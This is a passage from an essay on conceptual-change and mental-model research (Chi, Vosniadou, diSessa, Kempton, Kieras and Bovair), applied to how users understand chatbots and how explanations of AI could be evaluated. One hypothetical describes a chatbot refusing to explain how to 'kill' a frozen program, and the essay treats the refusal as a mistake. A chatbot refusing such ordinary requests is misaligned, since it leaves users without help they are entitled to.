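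Chi attributes the most persistent misconceptions to learners lacking the category they need. Most students recognise that heat transfer is a process, for example, but still misunderstand it. She thinks they know only the kind of process she calls sequential and have no schema for the kind she calls emergent.

Airplanes and geese can both fly in a V. Airplanes form one because the lead pilot tells the others where to fly, so this is a sequential process, with an identifiable cause and an intended result. Geese form one through an emergent process. Each goose flies slightly behind another because air resistance is lowest there, and the V forms without any goose giving orders or aiming for it.

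In emergent processes, the parts can move against the overall pattern. Oxygen passes from the lungs into the blood because its molecules move randomly and there are more of them in the lungs. Some molecules travel the other way, but fewer of them. Nothing pushes the oxygen into the blood, so a student who looks for such a cause will not find one.

Chi says that to correct a misconception of this kind, teachers must first build the missing schema and then place the new concept in it. Slotta (2010), who worked with her as a doctoral student, describes an experiment on this. One group of physics novices studied the general features of emergent processes through animated examples, such as predator-prey relationships and the behaviour of gases. A control group spent the time on a task that taught nothing about such processes. Both groups then studied electric current. The trained group changed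 both their answers to conceptual problems and the way they talked about current. The training contained nothing about electricity, so the result suggests that a general schema can help people understand a new topic.

### How far a neural network resembles the geese

People might misunderstand AI because they lack the emergent schema. Chi doesn't discuss neural networks, so the comparison below extends her scheme. A neural network consists of many simple units, usually arranged in layers. Each unit combines the numbers it receives according to its weights and passes on the result. In Chi's terms, the units are the agents and the network's output is the overall pattern. The table compares the ten features she uses to identify an emergent process with a trained network producing an output.

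| In an emergent process | In a trained neural network | Fit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All the agents together cause the pattern | Very many units contribute to a typical output, and no single unit causes it | Good |
| All agents have equal status | Switching off some units does much more damage than switching off others | Poor |
| Local events need not match the pattern | Every unit can do its arithmetic correctly while the answer is false | Good |
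| Agents pursue local goals, ignorant of the pattern | A unit only combines its inputs, but training set its weights to improve the whole output | Partial |
| The pattern is the net result of many changes over time | Layers transform numbers in a fixed order | Poor |
| All agents behave in much the same way | Units use similar formulas, but their weights make them respond to different things | Poor |
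| Agents interact at random | Numbers travel along set connections | Poor |
| Agents interact simultaneously | Units in a layer can work at the same time, but the layers take turns | Partial |
| Agents interact independently of one another | Later layers depend on the results of earlier ones | Poor |
| Interactions continue after the pattern stops changing | The computation ends when the output is complete | Poor |

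The two good fits are probably the most useful for a user to learn. A user who understands that no single unit causes an answer will stop looking for the faulty part. Once users know that correct arithmetic can produce a false answer, they will see why an invented biography isn't necessarily a malfunction.

The rest of the comparison could mislead users. Chatbots often choose each word partly at random from the likely options, but their units don't bump into one another like molecules. Training is even less like the geese. A typical training procedure measures the error in the network's output and calculates which way to adjust each weight to reduce it. This resembles the lead pilot giving directions, except that no person decides what the individual weights should be. A user who learned about AI from the geese might wrongly conclude that nobody aimed at the result and that the developers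 therefore had little influence over it.

A neural network therefore doesn't fit neatly into either of Chi's categories, and users may be forming a new category for chatbots, somewhere between person and artefact. An explanation that teaches the two features that fit would be better than one that presents the network as another emergent process.

Suppose a chatbot refuses to explain how to "kill" a frozen program, and the user wants to know who wrote the rule against that word. The refusal comes from training on many examples of dangerous requests, not from a keyword filter. If the company replies that the network "learned" to refuse, the user may imagine a rule that the machine wrote for itself. A feature attribution that highlights the word "kill" would make such a rule seem even more likely.

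On Chi's account, the user first needs some idea of how a system can behave consistently without a separate rule for each behaviour. A simulation might provide this by letting the user switch off units one at a time, which usually leaves the refusal intact, and then switch off large groups, which makes the behaviour break down. The company could then explain how the training examples had made the system more likely to refuse similar-sounding requests. This is a lot to ask of someone with a frozen program. Slotta calls part of his own training "boring", and his participants were in an experiment. For many everyday purposes, it would be more sensible to tell the user that the refusal was a mistake and suggest another wording.

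### Whether people stay in one category

Slotta and Chi drew a strict conclusion for teaching. They advised teachers not to build a bridge from a substance-based idea to the correct one, and to avoid language and analogies that might reinforce it, such as comparing electric current to flowing water. Gupta, Hammer and Redish (2008), in *The Case for Dynamic Models of Learners' Ontologies in Physics*, objected that both experts and beginners move between categories all the time, and often reason better for it. (An ontology here means a person's set of basic categories.)

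Slotta and Chi inferred people's categories from their words. If a student said that current "gets used up", they counted this as evidence that the student thought of current as a substance. Gupta and colleagues applied the same method to physicists. One physicist told a university audience to imagine taking a "bubble of magnetic field" and squashing it. An expert in Slotta and Chi's own interviews described the energy that a stove was "pumping out". These people understood the physics, so substance words alone can't show that someone has made a category mistake.

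Their main example of a beginner is Kimberly, a student in a physics course for future elementary school teachers. Early in one class, she described light bulbs as "sharing" the current. Less than an hour later, she compared electrons to a string running through a tunnel. The string has to move at the same speed everywhere or it will break, and this helped her explain why the current is the same all the way around a simple circuit.

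The following week, Kimberly described current that flows out of the batteries and "breaks out" into two paths, and concluded that the amounts in the two paths must add up to the total, which is Kirchhoff's current law. She reached it by treating current as a kind of stuff, so a teacher who had forbidden that way of thinking might have made the law harder for her to see.

Gupta and colleagues also dispute that each process has one correct category. Chi uses blood circulation as a standard example of a process with direct causes, but some scientists model it as the collective result of many interacting particles. Circulation also has several of the features Chi calls emergent. The heart, valves and blood cells all act at the same time, and a heart can keep beating for a few seconds after a surgeon removes it. Mixed results like those for the neural network may therefore be normal, and may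 reflect Chi's categories as much as they reflect AI.

Their evidence consists mostly of individual cases. They found the cases typical of their experience as physicists and teachers, but acknowledged that they had not formally studied how common such reasoning is. They also accepted that people can get stuck in one category in a particular situation and draw wrong conclusions from it, but they rejected the idea that this is a fixed property of the person's mind.

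Slotta defended the theory in *In Defense of Chi's Ontological Incompatibility Hypothesis*, and the critics responded. A physics education researcher welcomed the "spirited exchange" in the blog post *Intuitive ontologies and the possibilities for instruction* (2011) but sided with the critics. Slotta and Chi had already allowed for some flexibility in earlier work, quoted in Baily's *Perspectives in Quantum Physics* (2011), where they wrote that physics experts keep substance-based ideas "in parallel" with their process views and know when to abandon them. Conceptual change could then mean learning a second way of thinking and when to use it, without losing the old one.

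This makes the two positions much closer than the titles suggest. Baily and Finkelstein point out in *Ontological Flexibility and the Learning of Quantum Mechanics* (2014) that both sides accept several parallel categories for one concept, provided that people understand the limits of each. Slotta's training experiment doesn't decide between the positions, because it shows that people benefit from learning a new category, but not that they must give up the old one. By his 2010 essay, Slotta was less committed to the view that learners must get the right category before they can learn the rest.

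The remaining disagreement is whether an explanation should avoid the wrong category. A designer who followed Slotta and Chi's advice would avoid words like "memory" and "knowledge" for a chatbot, because they suggest stored items. One who followed Gupta and colleagues would allow these words and show users where they mislead. The second approach seems more practical, because users will keep saying that a chatbot "knows" things whatever the designer does, and the idea of storage helps them understand why a model can recite a famous poem.

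The dispute is also a reason for evaluators to use Chi's four kinds to describe how someone is reasoning about a particular question rather than to label the person. Baily and Finkelstein asked physics students about electrons in two settings. More than half of those who described the electron as a wave when it passed through a pair of slits also agreed that an electron in an atom always has a definite position, as a particle would. Asking about only one setting would have given a misleading picture of what these students believed.

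To test a user who thinks the chatbot retrieves its answers from a database, the evaluator could add a question about a famous poem to the earlier questions about a nonexistent prime minister and a real prime minister's dates. A user who says the chatbot "looks up" the poem but expects it could get the dates wrong may understand the system well enough. A user who says it "generates" everything but trusts the dates because they must be on file still has the misconception.

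## Whether users hold a coherent theory or separate fragments

A user may say that a chatbot "looks up" a famous poem but "makes up" a biography. These claims could come from a single theory about when chatbots retrieve text and when they invent it, or from two ideas that the user has never compared. Researchers on conceptual change have argued for decades about which is more typical. The psychologist Stella Vosniadou holds that people's early beliefs about a subject form a fairly coherent theory. The education researcher Andrea diSessa holds that they are a large collection of small intuitions, and that the situation determines which ones come to mind.

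### Framework theory and the shape of the earth

In Vosniadou's framework theory, children take a few basic assumptions, which she calls presuppositions, from everyday experience. In astronomy, two of them are that the ground is flat and that unsupported things fall. Presuppositions limit which new ideas make sense to a child, and this gives the child's beliefs some coherence, even though children don't state or test their presuppositions as a scientist would.

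If a teacher says that the earth is round without addressing the child's presuppositions, the child needs a picture that fits both the presuppositions and what the teacher said. Vosniadou calls this picture a synthetic model. Vosniadou and Brewer (1992), in *Mental Models of the Earth*, looked for such models among 60 American children, 20 each from the first, third and fifth grades. They asked the children to draw the earth and to answer open questions, such as whether it has an edge.

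Many answers seemed contradictory. For example, some children said the earth was round but also that people could fall off its edge. The researchers worked out how a child with each possible model of the earth would answer the whole set of questions, then looked for the model that best fitted each child's answers.

| Model | What the child pictured | Children |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sphere | A ball with people living all around it | 23 |
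| Flattened sphere | A ball with flat areas where people live | 4 |
| Hollow sphere | A ball with people on flat ground inside it | 12 |
| Dual earth | Flat ground under our feet, and a round earth in the sky | 8 |
| Disc | A flat, round earth | 1 |
| Rectangle | A flat, rectangular earth | 1 |
| Mixed | No consistent model | 11 |

Of the 60 children, 49 consistently used a single model of the earth, though not all the same one. Only three of the first-graders had the correct model. The pancake earth is the best-known example from this research, but at most five children had a model like it. The hollow sphere was much more common. It is also rather clever, because it makes the earth a ball while keeping the ground flat and explaining why nobody falls off. *Mental Models of the Day/Night Cycle* (Vosniadou and Brewer, 1994) again found that most children consistently used one of a small number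 of models.

The dual earth is harder to interpret. According to the blog post *How Children Learn the Earth Isn't Flat*, these children described something flat when asked about "the ground" and something round when asked about "the Earth". Vosniadou and Brewer concluded that the children had one model containing two earths. But the children could also have had two separate ideas, each prompted by a different word, as diSessa would expect.

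An AI explanation could produce a synthetic model too. Suppose a user assumes that an answer must exist somewhere before a chatbot can give it. The company explains that the chatbot was trained on a large amount of text and generates answers by predicting likely words. The user might conclude that the chatbot stores all that text and gives the answer that occurs in it most often. This sounds much better than the idea that the chatbot looks up answers in a database, because it includes training and likelihood, but the user still assumes that the answer must already exist somewhere.

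### Knowledge in pieces

diSessa calls his theory knowledge in pieces. Many of the pieces are what he calls phenomenological primitives. They are phenomenological because people pick them up from how things appear to behave, and primitive because they seem to need no further explanation.

One such fragment is the intuition that more effort brings more result and more resistance brings less. It works well for pushing a heavy box. But when people cover the nozzle of a vacuum cleaner and hear the pitch rise, they tend to say the motor is working harder against the blockage. In fact the motor spins faster because it has less air to move. Their mistake is to apply the intuition in a situation where it gives the wrong answer; the intuition itself is neither true nor false.

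The same primitive might lead a chatbot user to trust an answer more because it took longer to arrive. That is reasonable if the chatbot spent the time working through the problem, but not if busy servers caused the delay.

On the fragments view, learning reorganises the pieces rather than deleting them. Physicists still use the idea of effort and resistance when they think about how voltage drives current through a circuit, but they have learned where it applies. Similarly, a chatbot user can keep the idea that the chatbot looks things up, which is roughly right when web search is on, but needs to learn that it is wrong when web search is off.

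Framework theory also allows for gradual change, and both theories accept that old ideas affect what people learn. They disagree about how widely a person applies one idea. If the user's assumption about stored answers is part of a framework, it should affect what they say about many AI systems. If it is a separate fragment, it may affect what they say about a chatbot but not an image generator.

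### The dispute over force

The two sides tested their theories against each other on children's ideas of force. For *The Changing Meanings of Force* (2002), Christos Ioannides and Vosniadou interviewed 105 Greek children, from kindergarten to the ninth grade, about drawings of objects such as stones at rest or in motion. They coded whether each child thought a force was present and why, then compared the child's answers with the patterns that several meanings of force would produce. For example, some children thought of force as a property of big or heavy objects, and others as something an object acquires when it is set moving. Almost nine in ten children gave answers that fitted one of the meanings tested.

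diSessa, Gillespie and Esterly reported a close but not exact repetition with American students in *Coherence Versus Fragmentation in the Development of the Concept of Force* (2004). Using the Greek study's definitions of each meaning, they did not find the same consistency. They then added new situations and asked about more aspects of force. The students paid attention to features that the original scheme left out, and changed their answers systematically when those features changed. Even students who seemed to share a meaning of force reasoned differently about the new situations.

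Much of the disagreement comes from different standards for calling a child's idea coherent. Ioannides and Vosniadou required consistent answers about whether and why a force was present in a limited set of situations. diSessa's team also required the idea to carry over to new situations and to account for the rest of what students said about force. The same child could meet the Greek standard but not the American one. Language may also have contributed, because the Greek word for force, *dynami*, also means strength or power. A child who says that a big stone has *dynami* may just mean that it is strong.

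An evaluator of AI explanations must also choose how varied the questions should be. Users will probably look consistent if every question asks whether a chatbot looks up facts about politicians, but the same users might look confused when asked about poems, pictures and legal cases.

### How the questions affect the result

Later research cast doubt on the earth study's questions. Nobes, Frède and Panagiotaki (2022), in *Astronomers' representations of the earth and day / night cycle*, gave the children's test to 44 astronomers in Paris and Toulouse (27 professionals, the rest graduate students or postdoctoral researchers). Many gave two or more seemingly contradictory answers to the same question. Even when the researchers counted only each astronomer's most scientific answers, fewer than half scored as having a coherent scientific model of the earth.

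The astronomers knew the earth's shape, but they told the researchers that many of the questions were confusing and ambiguous. The words "earth", "sky" and "edge" had caused similar problems in earlier work with other adults. When a team including two of the same researchers reworded the test for six- and seven-year-olds, the children gave more scientific answers than the astronomers had given to the original.

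But the new wording may have helped the children too much by asking them to imagine looking at the earth from a spaceship. A child who believes in two earths could describe the one in the sky as round. The astronomers' results therefore make the original test look unreliable, but they don't prove that every child who gave an odd answer understood the earth correctly.

Other studies also suggest that the results depend on the method. In 2003, Nobes, Moore and colleagues interviewed 167 children aged four to eight, letting them choose between plastic models and asking questions with fixed answers. They found little sign of strong intuitions that the earth is flat. In *Children's representations of the earth*, Panagiotaki, Nobes and Banerjee compared methods with 59 six-year-olds. Methods like Vosniadou's produced evidence of naive models, while other methods suggested fragmented knowledge.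 However, choosing a model is easier than drawing one, and a child may recognise a globe as the approved answer without being able to reason from it.

The most direct challenge came from a 2011 study, described by Nobes and colleagues, that used Vosniadou's drawings and questions. The researchers got results similar to hers when they used her coding scheme, but when they tested the same data statistically for coherence, the evidence for naive models disappeared. The models therefore depended partly on how the researchers sorted the answers.

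These critics think young children have no real theory of the earth's shape until they pick up facts from other people, whereas diSessa, who mostly studied mechanics, gives a larger role to what children observe for themselves. Evidence against coherent models of the earth therefore only partly supports his account of where the fragments come from.

Anyone designing a questionnaire about AI should first try it on people who build the systems, because a flawed question can count an expert's reasonable answer as a misconception. For example, an engineer might say that a chatbot stores text, thinking of the passages it can recite.

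### What each theory requires of an evaluation

If users have coherent theories, an evaluator can identify them with a few well-chosen questions, as Chi's team did with the single-loop model of circulation. The main task would be to find the core assumption and check whether the explanation has changed it. A good question for the user who thinks the chatbot picks the most common stored answer would be, "Could it write a sentence that nobody has ever written before?" Someone who still assumes every answer already exists should say no. If the assumption changes, the user's other answers should improve too, including those about situations the explanation didn't mention.

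If users hold separate fragments of knowledge, a correct answer to one question is weak evidence that they will answer the next correctly. An explanation that corrects what someone thinks about invented biographies may not change what they think about invented court cases. The evaluator would have to test for the same idea in several products and situations, before and after the explanation, and report where it changed. An average score could hide a large improvement in one situation and none in the others.

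The two theories also predict different patterns of answers, which an evaluator could compare. Suppose the evaluator asks 200 people whether a chatbot has a stored copy of the sentence it just wrote about a prime minister, whether an image generator has one of the cat it just drew, and whether a translation app has a stored translation of the sentence they just typed. On each question, 40% say yes.

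Suppose 40% of 200 people answer yes to a question about each of three products. If their three answers are unrelated, about $0.4^3 = 0.064$ of them, or 13 people, should say yes every time. If everyone applies one theory to all three products, 40%, or 80 people, should do so. A result near 13 would favour fragments, and one near 80 would favour a coherent theory.

A result in between would be harder to interpret. People who know more about computers may do better on all three questions without having a theory that connects them, which would raise the number of consistent answers. Ambiguous questions would add noise and probably lower that number. The evaluator also has to choose products in which the idea is equally wrong. A phone that unlocks by recognising its owner's face does store a record of that face for comparison, so a user who mentions storage there may be right.

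### How teenagers explain AI systems

Most direct evidence on how people understand AI comes from researchers who already favour the knowledge-in-pieces view. In *Investigating Youths' Everyday Understanding of Machine Learning Applications*, Morales-Navarro and Kafai (2024) ran a two-hour workshop at an American science centre and analysed what 11 teenagers said there. The teenagers worked in groups to explain four products: a TikTok filter, Amazon's voice assistant Alexa, a baseball cap that responds to cheering, and a toy bat that responds to the position of its wings. None had taken a course on machine learning, in which a system learns patterns from examples.

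The researchers found that the teenagers had two main pieces of knowledge. They knew that these products learn from examples, and that the products recognise patterns in their input and respond accordingly. The teenagers said almost nothing about how the learning happens. The researchers regard both pieces as useful starting points for teaching, because "pattern recognition" is already close to the technical idea of a model.

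One boy, Jamar, first insisted that the cap contained an example of a crowd cheering at a Phillies game. When another teenager asked about a Padres game, he decided that the team didn't matter, because the system would find a pattern in the examples of cheering. Morales-Navarro and Kafai treat this as a sign of fragmented knowledge. Jamar could equally have had one idea and improved it in response to a good question.

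Several teenagers talked about more than one product, and their explanations were sometimes consistent. Rafik said that the bat had learned from examples which wing positions counted as up and down, and that the filter used a pattern common to faces. Framework theory would predict roughly this kind of consistency, but two remarks aren't enough to establish that he had a theory.

A longer workshop gives stronger signs that users hold separate fragments. In *Building to Understand*, Morales-Navarro, Noh and colleagues (2026) followed 16 teenagers who spent a week building tiny language models that generated recipes, film scripts and song lyrics. The teenagers collected the training text, chose settings, examined the output and revised their data. From 26 hours of recordings, the researchers identified ten technical ideas among the teenagers, some of which conflict. These include that a model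 predicts the most probable next piece of text, gives the average answer, condenses its data, and searches its data.

The same teenager often expressed more than one of these ideas. Meow Meow said that a model bases its output on the probability of words, but also that it condenses the dataset and searches the data. Darwin said that the AI "starts with searching, then it thinks of it", and then finds the most efficient answer. Elsewhere he called efficient answers the "most common answers".

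The researchers see contradictions here, but Darwin's account could also be a synthetic model. It resembles the imagined user's belief that a chatbot keeps its training text and picks the most common answer. Meow Meow might have pictured a model that searches a condensed copy of its data. The word "search" is also ambiguous, because the teenagers had searched the internet for training text. In one explanation, Meow Meow put searching before training, where it could describe collecting data.

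A follow-up question could have helped distinguish these readings. Darwin's team built a recipe generator that produced instructions such as "then then mix well with lavender", and an interviewer could have asked him where the model found that line. If Darwin said that it must be somewhere in the recipes, he would be applying the search idea consistently. If he said that the model had put the words together by chance, he would be using another idea for a different kind of output.

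Some of the inconsistency may have had little to do with knowledge. Drummer Boy asked another teenager what would happen if someone sued him for using their lyrics. A few minutes later, he said his own team's recipes came from the internet and that anyone could use them. Morales-Navarro and colleagues see this as evidence that ideas depend on context, but people also tend to judge their own projects more kindly than other people's.

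Neither workshop tested whether fragments explained the teenagers' remarks better than a coherent theory. The researchers looked for pieces of knowledge and, in the longer workshop, deliberately didn't count how often each appeared. The participants were also learning as they spoke, and even framework theory predicts some inconsistency during learning. Individual interviews would be more informative. In the research plan *Investigating Youth's Technical and Ethical Understanding of Generative Language Models* (2025), Morales-Navarro proposed interviewing 16 teenagers before and after they built and tested language models, to see how the connections between their ideas changed.

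Asking the same people about different systems is another way to distinguish the theories. Marx, Leonhardt and Bergner (2026) did this with 83 German students in *Impact of a Data-driven Teaching Approach on 9th Graders Conceptual Understanding*. After a single workshop, the students improved more on questions about text generation than on those about face recognition.

Overall, the evidence on AI weakly favours knowledge in pieces. It shows that what people say about AI can vary with the product and the conversation, but not that they lack a broader theory. None of these studies compared the pattern of each person's answers with what chance would produce.

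An evaluator who doesn't know whether users hold a coherent theory or separate fragments can still choose to ask about several products, because one possible mistake is more serious than the other. If users have coherent theories, asking about several products wastes a few minutes of their time. If they have fragments and the evaluator asks about only one product, a company could conclude that its explanation corrected a misconception that users will apply again when they open a different app.

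## Mental models of devices and what a user must be able to predict

Physics students are supposed to learn the physicist's idea of force, whatever they later do with it, but how much people need to know about a machine's workings depends on what they want it to do. Psychologists studied this in the early 1980s with calculators, control panels and thermostats. Their results help in choosing a target model for an AI explanation.

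### Running a model in the mind

The collection *Mental Models* (1983), edited by Dedre Gentner and Albert Stevens, brought together much of the early work. In one chapter, Johan de Kleer and John Seely Brown analysed how someone could work out what an electric buzzer does from its parts. Current turns a coil into a magnet, which pulls a metal arm away from its contact and breaks the circuit. The coil loses its magnetism, the arm springs back, and the cycle starts again. Someone who steps through this sequence is running the model, and can run it again with one part changed, such as an arm too stiff to move.

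De Kleer and Brown wanted the description of each part not to assume that the whole device works. "The arm buzzes when current flows" is true of a working buzzer but doesn't help explain a broken one. "The chatbot finds the answer" has the same fault, because it doesn't let the user predict what happens when there is no answer to find.

In *Some Observations on Mental Models*, another chapter of the collection, Norman distinguished the system itself, the conceptual model that designers or teachers devise to represent it accurately, and the mental model that the user has. For an AI explanation, the conceptual model is the target model. Norman added a fourth item, the researcher's account of the user's mental model. That account can also be wrong, as the dispute over children's drawings of the earth showed.

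Norman watched experienced calculator users think aloud while solving problems. Their mental models were incomplete and hard to run in their heads. The users forgot details and mixed up the features of different calculators. Many pressed the clear button several times, even on machines that didn't need clearing. One user habitually pressed the enter key twice and called it "just a superstition". Norman thought such habits were rather sensible, because an extra press takes little effort and lets the user follow one rule on every calculator.

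Good habits can mislead an evaluator who treats them as evidence of understanding. A chatbot user who starts a new conversation for every topic may know that earlier messages influence later answers, or may only have found that doing so seems to help.

Experience doesn't necessarily correct these models. *Mental Models in Human-Computer Interaction*, a National Academies review of the early research, describes a study by Mayer and Bayman in which students who were used to calculators predicted what a series of key presses would do. Although all of them could presumably use a calculator to add up a bill, some thought it calculated as soon as they pressed a number, some when they pressed plus, and others only when they pressed equals.

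### A control panel from *Star Trek*

In *The Role of a Mental Model in Learning to Operate a Device* (1983, published as a journal article in 1984), Kieras and Bovair tested whether knowing how a device works helps people operate it. Their device was a panel with a power switch, a three-way selector, two push buttons and four lights, and the goal was to make one of the lights flash. Forty people learned ten procedures, two for normal operation and eight for malfunctions.

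Half of the participants learned only the procedures. The other half first learned that the panel fired the phasers, a kind of ray gun, on the Starship Enterprise. A diagram showed power flowing from the ship to an energy booster and then to two accumulators, which stored it. The selector determined which accumulator would feed the phasers. This group had to pass a quiz on the device model before learning the same procedures as the first group.

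| Result | Learned the device model first | Learned only the procedures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average time to learn a procedure | 194 seconds | 270 seconds |
| Correct responses one week later | 78% | 71% |
| Use of a short cut one week later, when one existed | 48% | 16% |

Knowing the model saved people about 13 minutes over the ten procedures, but learning it took 19 minutes, so it isn't worth learning for someone who only needs a few fixed procedures. Four procedures contained unnecessary steps, and the model's larger benefit was that people who knew what the lights meant could see which steps to leave out.

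In a second experiment, ten new participants had to discover the procedures. The five who knew the device model made the light flash after an average of 7.4 actions, close to the minimum of seven that their method required. Four of the other five found a method that required only five actions, but they took an average of 26 actions to find it. People without the model said that the device seemed random or that the experimenters might be tricking them. After enough practice, the two groups were about equally efficient, so a test of practised users would not have shown the difference.

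The story helped, even though the starship was fictional, because the connections in the diagram matched the way the switches and lights behaved. Kieras and Bovair concluded that a device model is useful only if people can infer from it what to do. It can be superficial, and sometimes people don't need one at all. For example, most people can telephone another country without knowing anything about exchanges. In a follow-up, *A Simulation Model for Procedure Inference From a Mental Model*, Kieras reported that it was important for people to be able to infer the exact procedure, but not to have information about the system's overall function and principles.

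Even people who have a suitable model don't always use it. In one malfunction, a light showed that the main accumulator was working, yet the phasers didn't fire. The phasers had to be broken, so there was no point in trying the other accumulator. Most people tried it anyway, whether or not they had learned the model. A week after training, only 11% of those who had learned the model and 21% of the others responded correctly. Much like Norman's calculator users, they had apparently settled on a simple rule of trying the other accumulator if one failed.

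By this standard, telling chatbot users that the system has hundreds of billions of parameters helps very little, because they can't infer from it what to do. Telling them that the system can't access their other conversations is more useful, if that is true of the product. A chatbot can answer the same question differently on different days, so even with an excellent mental model, users can't work out an exact procedure to follow. But they can work out what to include in a question and when to check the answer.

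### A wrong theory that keeps the house warm

People can also make useful inferences from a false model. For *Two Theories of Home Heat Control*, Kempton (1986) interviewed people in Michigan about their thermostats. Some held a feedback theory, in which the thermostat senses the temperature and switches the furnace on or off. Others held a valve theory, in which a higher setting makes the furnace produce heat faster, as pressing harder on a gas pedal makes a car go faster. Engineers consider the feedback theory simplified but essentially correct. They reject the valve theory because the thermostat can't control how fast the furnace produces heat.

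Kempton's rough guess, based on small studies, was that 25% to 50% of Americans used at least part of the valve theory. Of the 12 people in his detailed interviews, two held the full theory and at least three held part of it. In a Welsh study of 38 homes, 62% of residents said that turning the thermostat up full would warm a cold house faster. Among 43 students in Massachusetts, between 24% and 46% would have set the thermostat above the temperature they wanted, depending on what the researchers had asked them beforehand. Kempton suspected that most people combined the two theories.

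The valve theory often leads to sensible behaviour. It implies that people should turn up the heat on colder days, which makes sense in many houses because some rooms get chilly even when the thermostat keeps its own room at a steady temperature. It also correctly predicts that a lower setting at night saves fuel. One woman's husband held the approved feedback theory but reasoned from it that reheating the house would use up everything they had saved. He had left out the fact that a warmer house loses more heat.

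But valve theorists have to keep adjusting the dial, and they waste fuel if they forget to turn it down. Automatic records from one New Jersey house showed that the thermostat setting changed at least hourly whenever someone seemed to be awake. Kempton attributed this to the valve theory, but he hadn't interviewed the household, and he acknowledged that the residents might simply have disagreed about the temperature.

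The theory was also hard to dislodge. One interviewee, Bill, remembered that his parents' furnace had switched itself on and off at night. He decided that some sophisticated thermostats must regulate themselves, but he kept his theory for ordinary ones. Seven months later, he told Kempton he had forgotten even this exception and had probably gone back to his old habits.

Kempton's best argument for the feedback theory is that people can improve it by adding to it, so it matters which theory they learn even if both work tolerably well. The mistaken husband needs only one more fact, about heat loss, which conceptual-change research would call enrichment. Someone with the valve theory must at some point give up the idea that a thermostat works like a valve, which is conceptual change. This is a good reason to prefer a target model that is true, even if incomplete, over a false one that would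 currently produce the same behaviour.

False models of AI, such as the idea that a chatbot is a database or has intentions, can be useful in the same way. But the mistakes they lead to can be harder to notice than an overheated house. For example, an invented court case can go unnoticed until a judge looks for it.

### A simplified machine for learners

Beginning programmers must be able to predict what a computer will do with each instruction, but they don't need to understand its electronics. In *The black box inside the glass box*, du Boulay, O'Shea and Monk (1981) described what beginners need to learn as a "notional machine", an idealised computer whose properties follow from the programming language. Two languages can therefore have different notional machines even if they run on the same hardware.

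A notional machine should have a small number of parts that interact in ways a beginner can easily follow. Learners should also be able to watch selected parts at work. du Boulay and colleagues used "commentary" to mean a running account of the machine, in text or pictures, on the learner's screen. Fincher, Jeuring and colleagues (2020), in *Notional Machines in Computing Education*, reviewed how researchers had since used notional machines, and collected examples from experienced teachers.

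Such a machine can include metaphors. In a version by Mayer, which the National Academies review describes, input arrives at a ticket window and the computer stores data in a file cabinet. A learner who reasons with the window and cabinet will correctly predict what the program does, even though neither exists. Comparing a word processor to a typewriter is less reliable. Beginners who relied on this comparison had little trouble with the letter keys but kept making mistakes with backspace and return, which worked differently on a typewriter.

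A notional machine for a chatbot might have these five parts:

| Part | What it does | What a user could predict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Page | Holds the text the chatbot is working from, including hidden instructions, the conversation so far and any files or search results | A detail from another conversation won't affect the answer unless something copies it onto the page |
| Generator | Adds text piece by piece, using patterns fixed in training | It can produce a convincing biography of someone who never existed |
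| Dice | Choose among the likely next pieces of text | Asking again may produce a different answer |
| Tools | Run searches or calculations and put the results on the page | With search off, the answer may miss last week's news |
| Notebook | Keeps selected notes for later conversations, if the product has a memory feature | The chatbot may repeat a misspelled name next week if the correction isn't in the notebook |

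This leaves out almost everything an engineer would find interesting, including the network's layers. It is still truthful in Kempton's sense, because a user could learn these details later without giving up any of the five parts. The interface could supply the commentary by showing what is on the page and labelling an answer "written without a search". Designers would need to adapt the machine to each product and revise it when the product changes, since a new memory feature could make an old prediction wrong.

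### Early studies of intelligent systems

People may use an intelligent system for weeks without forming a good model of it. Tullio, Dey and colleagues (2007), in *How it Works*, interviewed eight office workers over six weeks as they used a system that predicted when their managers would accept an interruption. The workers dropped some of their mistaken ideas about what information the system used, but the overall structure of their mental models stayed much the same. When evidence contradicted a model, they often found a way to fit the evidence into it. In Chi's terms, they corrected some false beliefs but kept the mental model those beliefs belonged to.

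Instruction can work faster. In 2012, Todd Kulesza, with Stumpf, Burnett and Kwan, taught people how a music recommender worked, and they quickly formed sound mental models of it. Those whose models improved most were more likely to get it to recommend songs they liked. In later work, Kulesza and his colleagues distinguished an explanation's soundness (how truthfully it describes the system) from its completeness (how much of the system it describes). Completeness improved users' mental models more than soundness did, but people lost trust in very unsound explanations.

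Both studies involved systems with fairly narrow functions. Someone who understands why a recommender chose a song can adjust the settings and hear the result, so the knowledge is useful almost immediately, as it was with the phaser panel. It is less obvious what a user of a text generator can do with an explanation of how it works.

### Teaching people how a writing assistant works

Researchers often distinguish a functional model, which covers how to use a system, from a structural model, which also covers how it works inside. UC Irvine's course notes *Mental models* give the usual advice that functional models are good for everyday use, while structural models are good for breakdowns but hard to learn from use alone. *From Use to Oversight* (Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a structural model would help people catch an AI writing assistant's errors.

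Forty-eight people who knew little about such assistants watched one of two videos, with half randomly assigned to each. The functional video lasted about four minutes and showed how to request suggestions and steer them with written instructions. The structural video lasted about nine minutes and covered the same material, but also included an explanation that a language model proposes likely continuations of the text, that the software filters them, and that the same model receives both the letter and the instructions.

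Participants then had 20 minutes to write a cover letter for a job. Whenever they asked for help, the assistant offered up to five suggestions, and two in every five contained a deliberate spelling or grammar mistake. The researchers expected people with the structural model to accept fewer of the flawed suggestions, as a pilot study with eight people had suggested.

The structural video taught people something. For example, 79% of those who saw it knew about the filtering, compared with 21% of the functional group. But 75% of the functional group already knew or guessed that suggestions were likely continuations of the text, so the structural video added least on arguably the most important point.

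The structural group, though better informed, did slightly worse at catching errors. On average, 23% of the suggestions they accepted contained a planted mistake, compared with 15% in the functional group. Someone choosing at random would have reached about 40%, so both groups avoided some mistakes. The structural group's finished letters also needed more corrections per word. The groups did not differ significantly in how often they requested, accepted or edited suggestions, or in the quality of their letters apart from these errors.

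This result is fragile. The difference in the share of faulty suggestions was not statistically significant. The number accepted per word did differ significantly, but not after the researchers accounted for native language. By chance, 67% of the functional group were native English speakers, compared with 42% of the structural group. The researchers reported this check for the accepted suggestions but not for errors in the finished letters. The experiment therefore gives little reason to think that understanding an AI system makes people careless, though it does count against the assumption that understanding will make them more careful.

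Rismani and colleagues suggest that the structural group may have trusted the assistant too much. That group found it somewhat easier to use, although the difference did not meet the stricter threshold set for multiple comparisons. More specifically, participants may have misread one of the facts they had learned. The filter removed duplicates and blocked content, but someone told that software filters the suggestions could reasonably assume that it also removes bad ones. The researchers did not ask about this.

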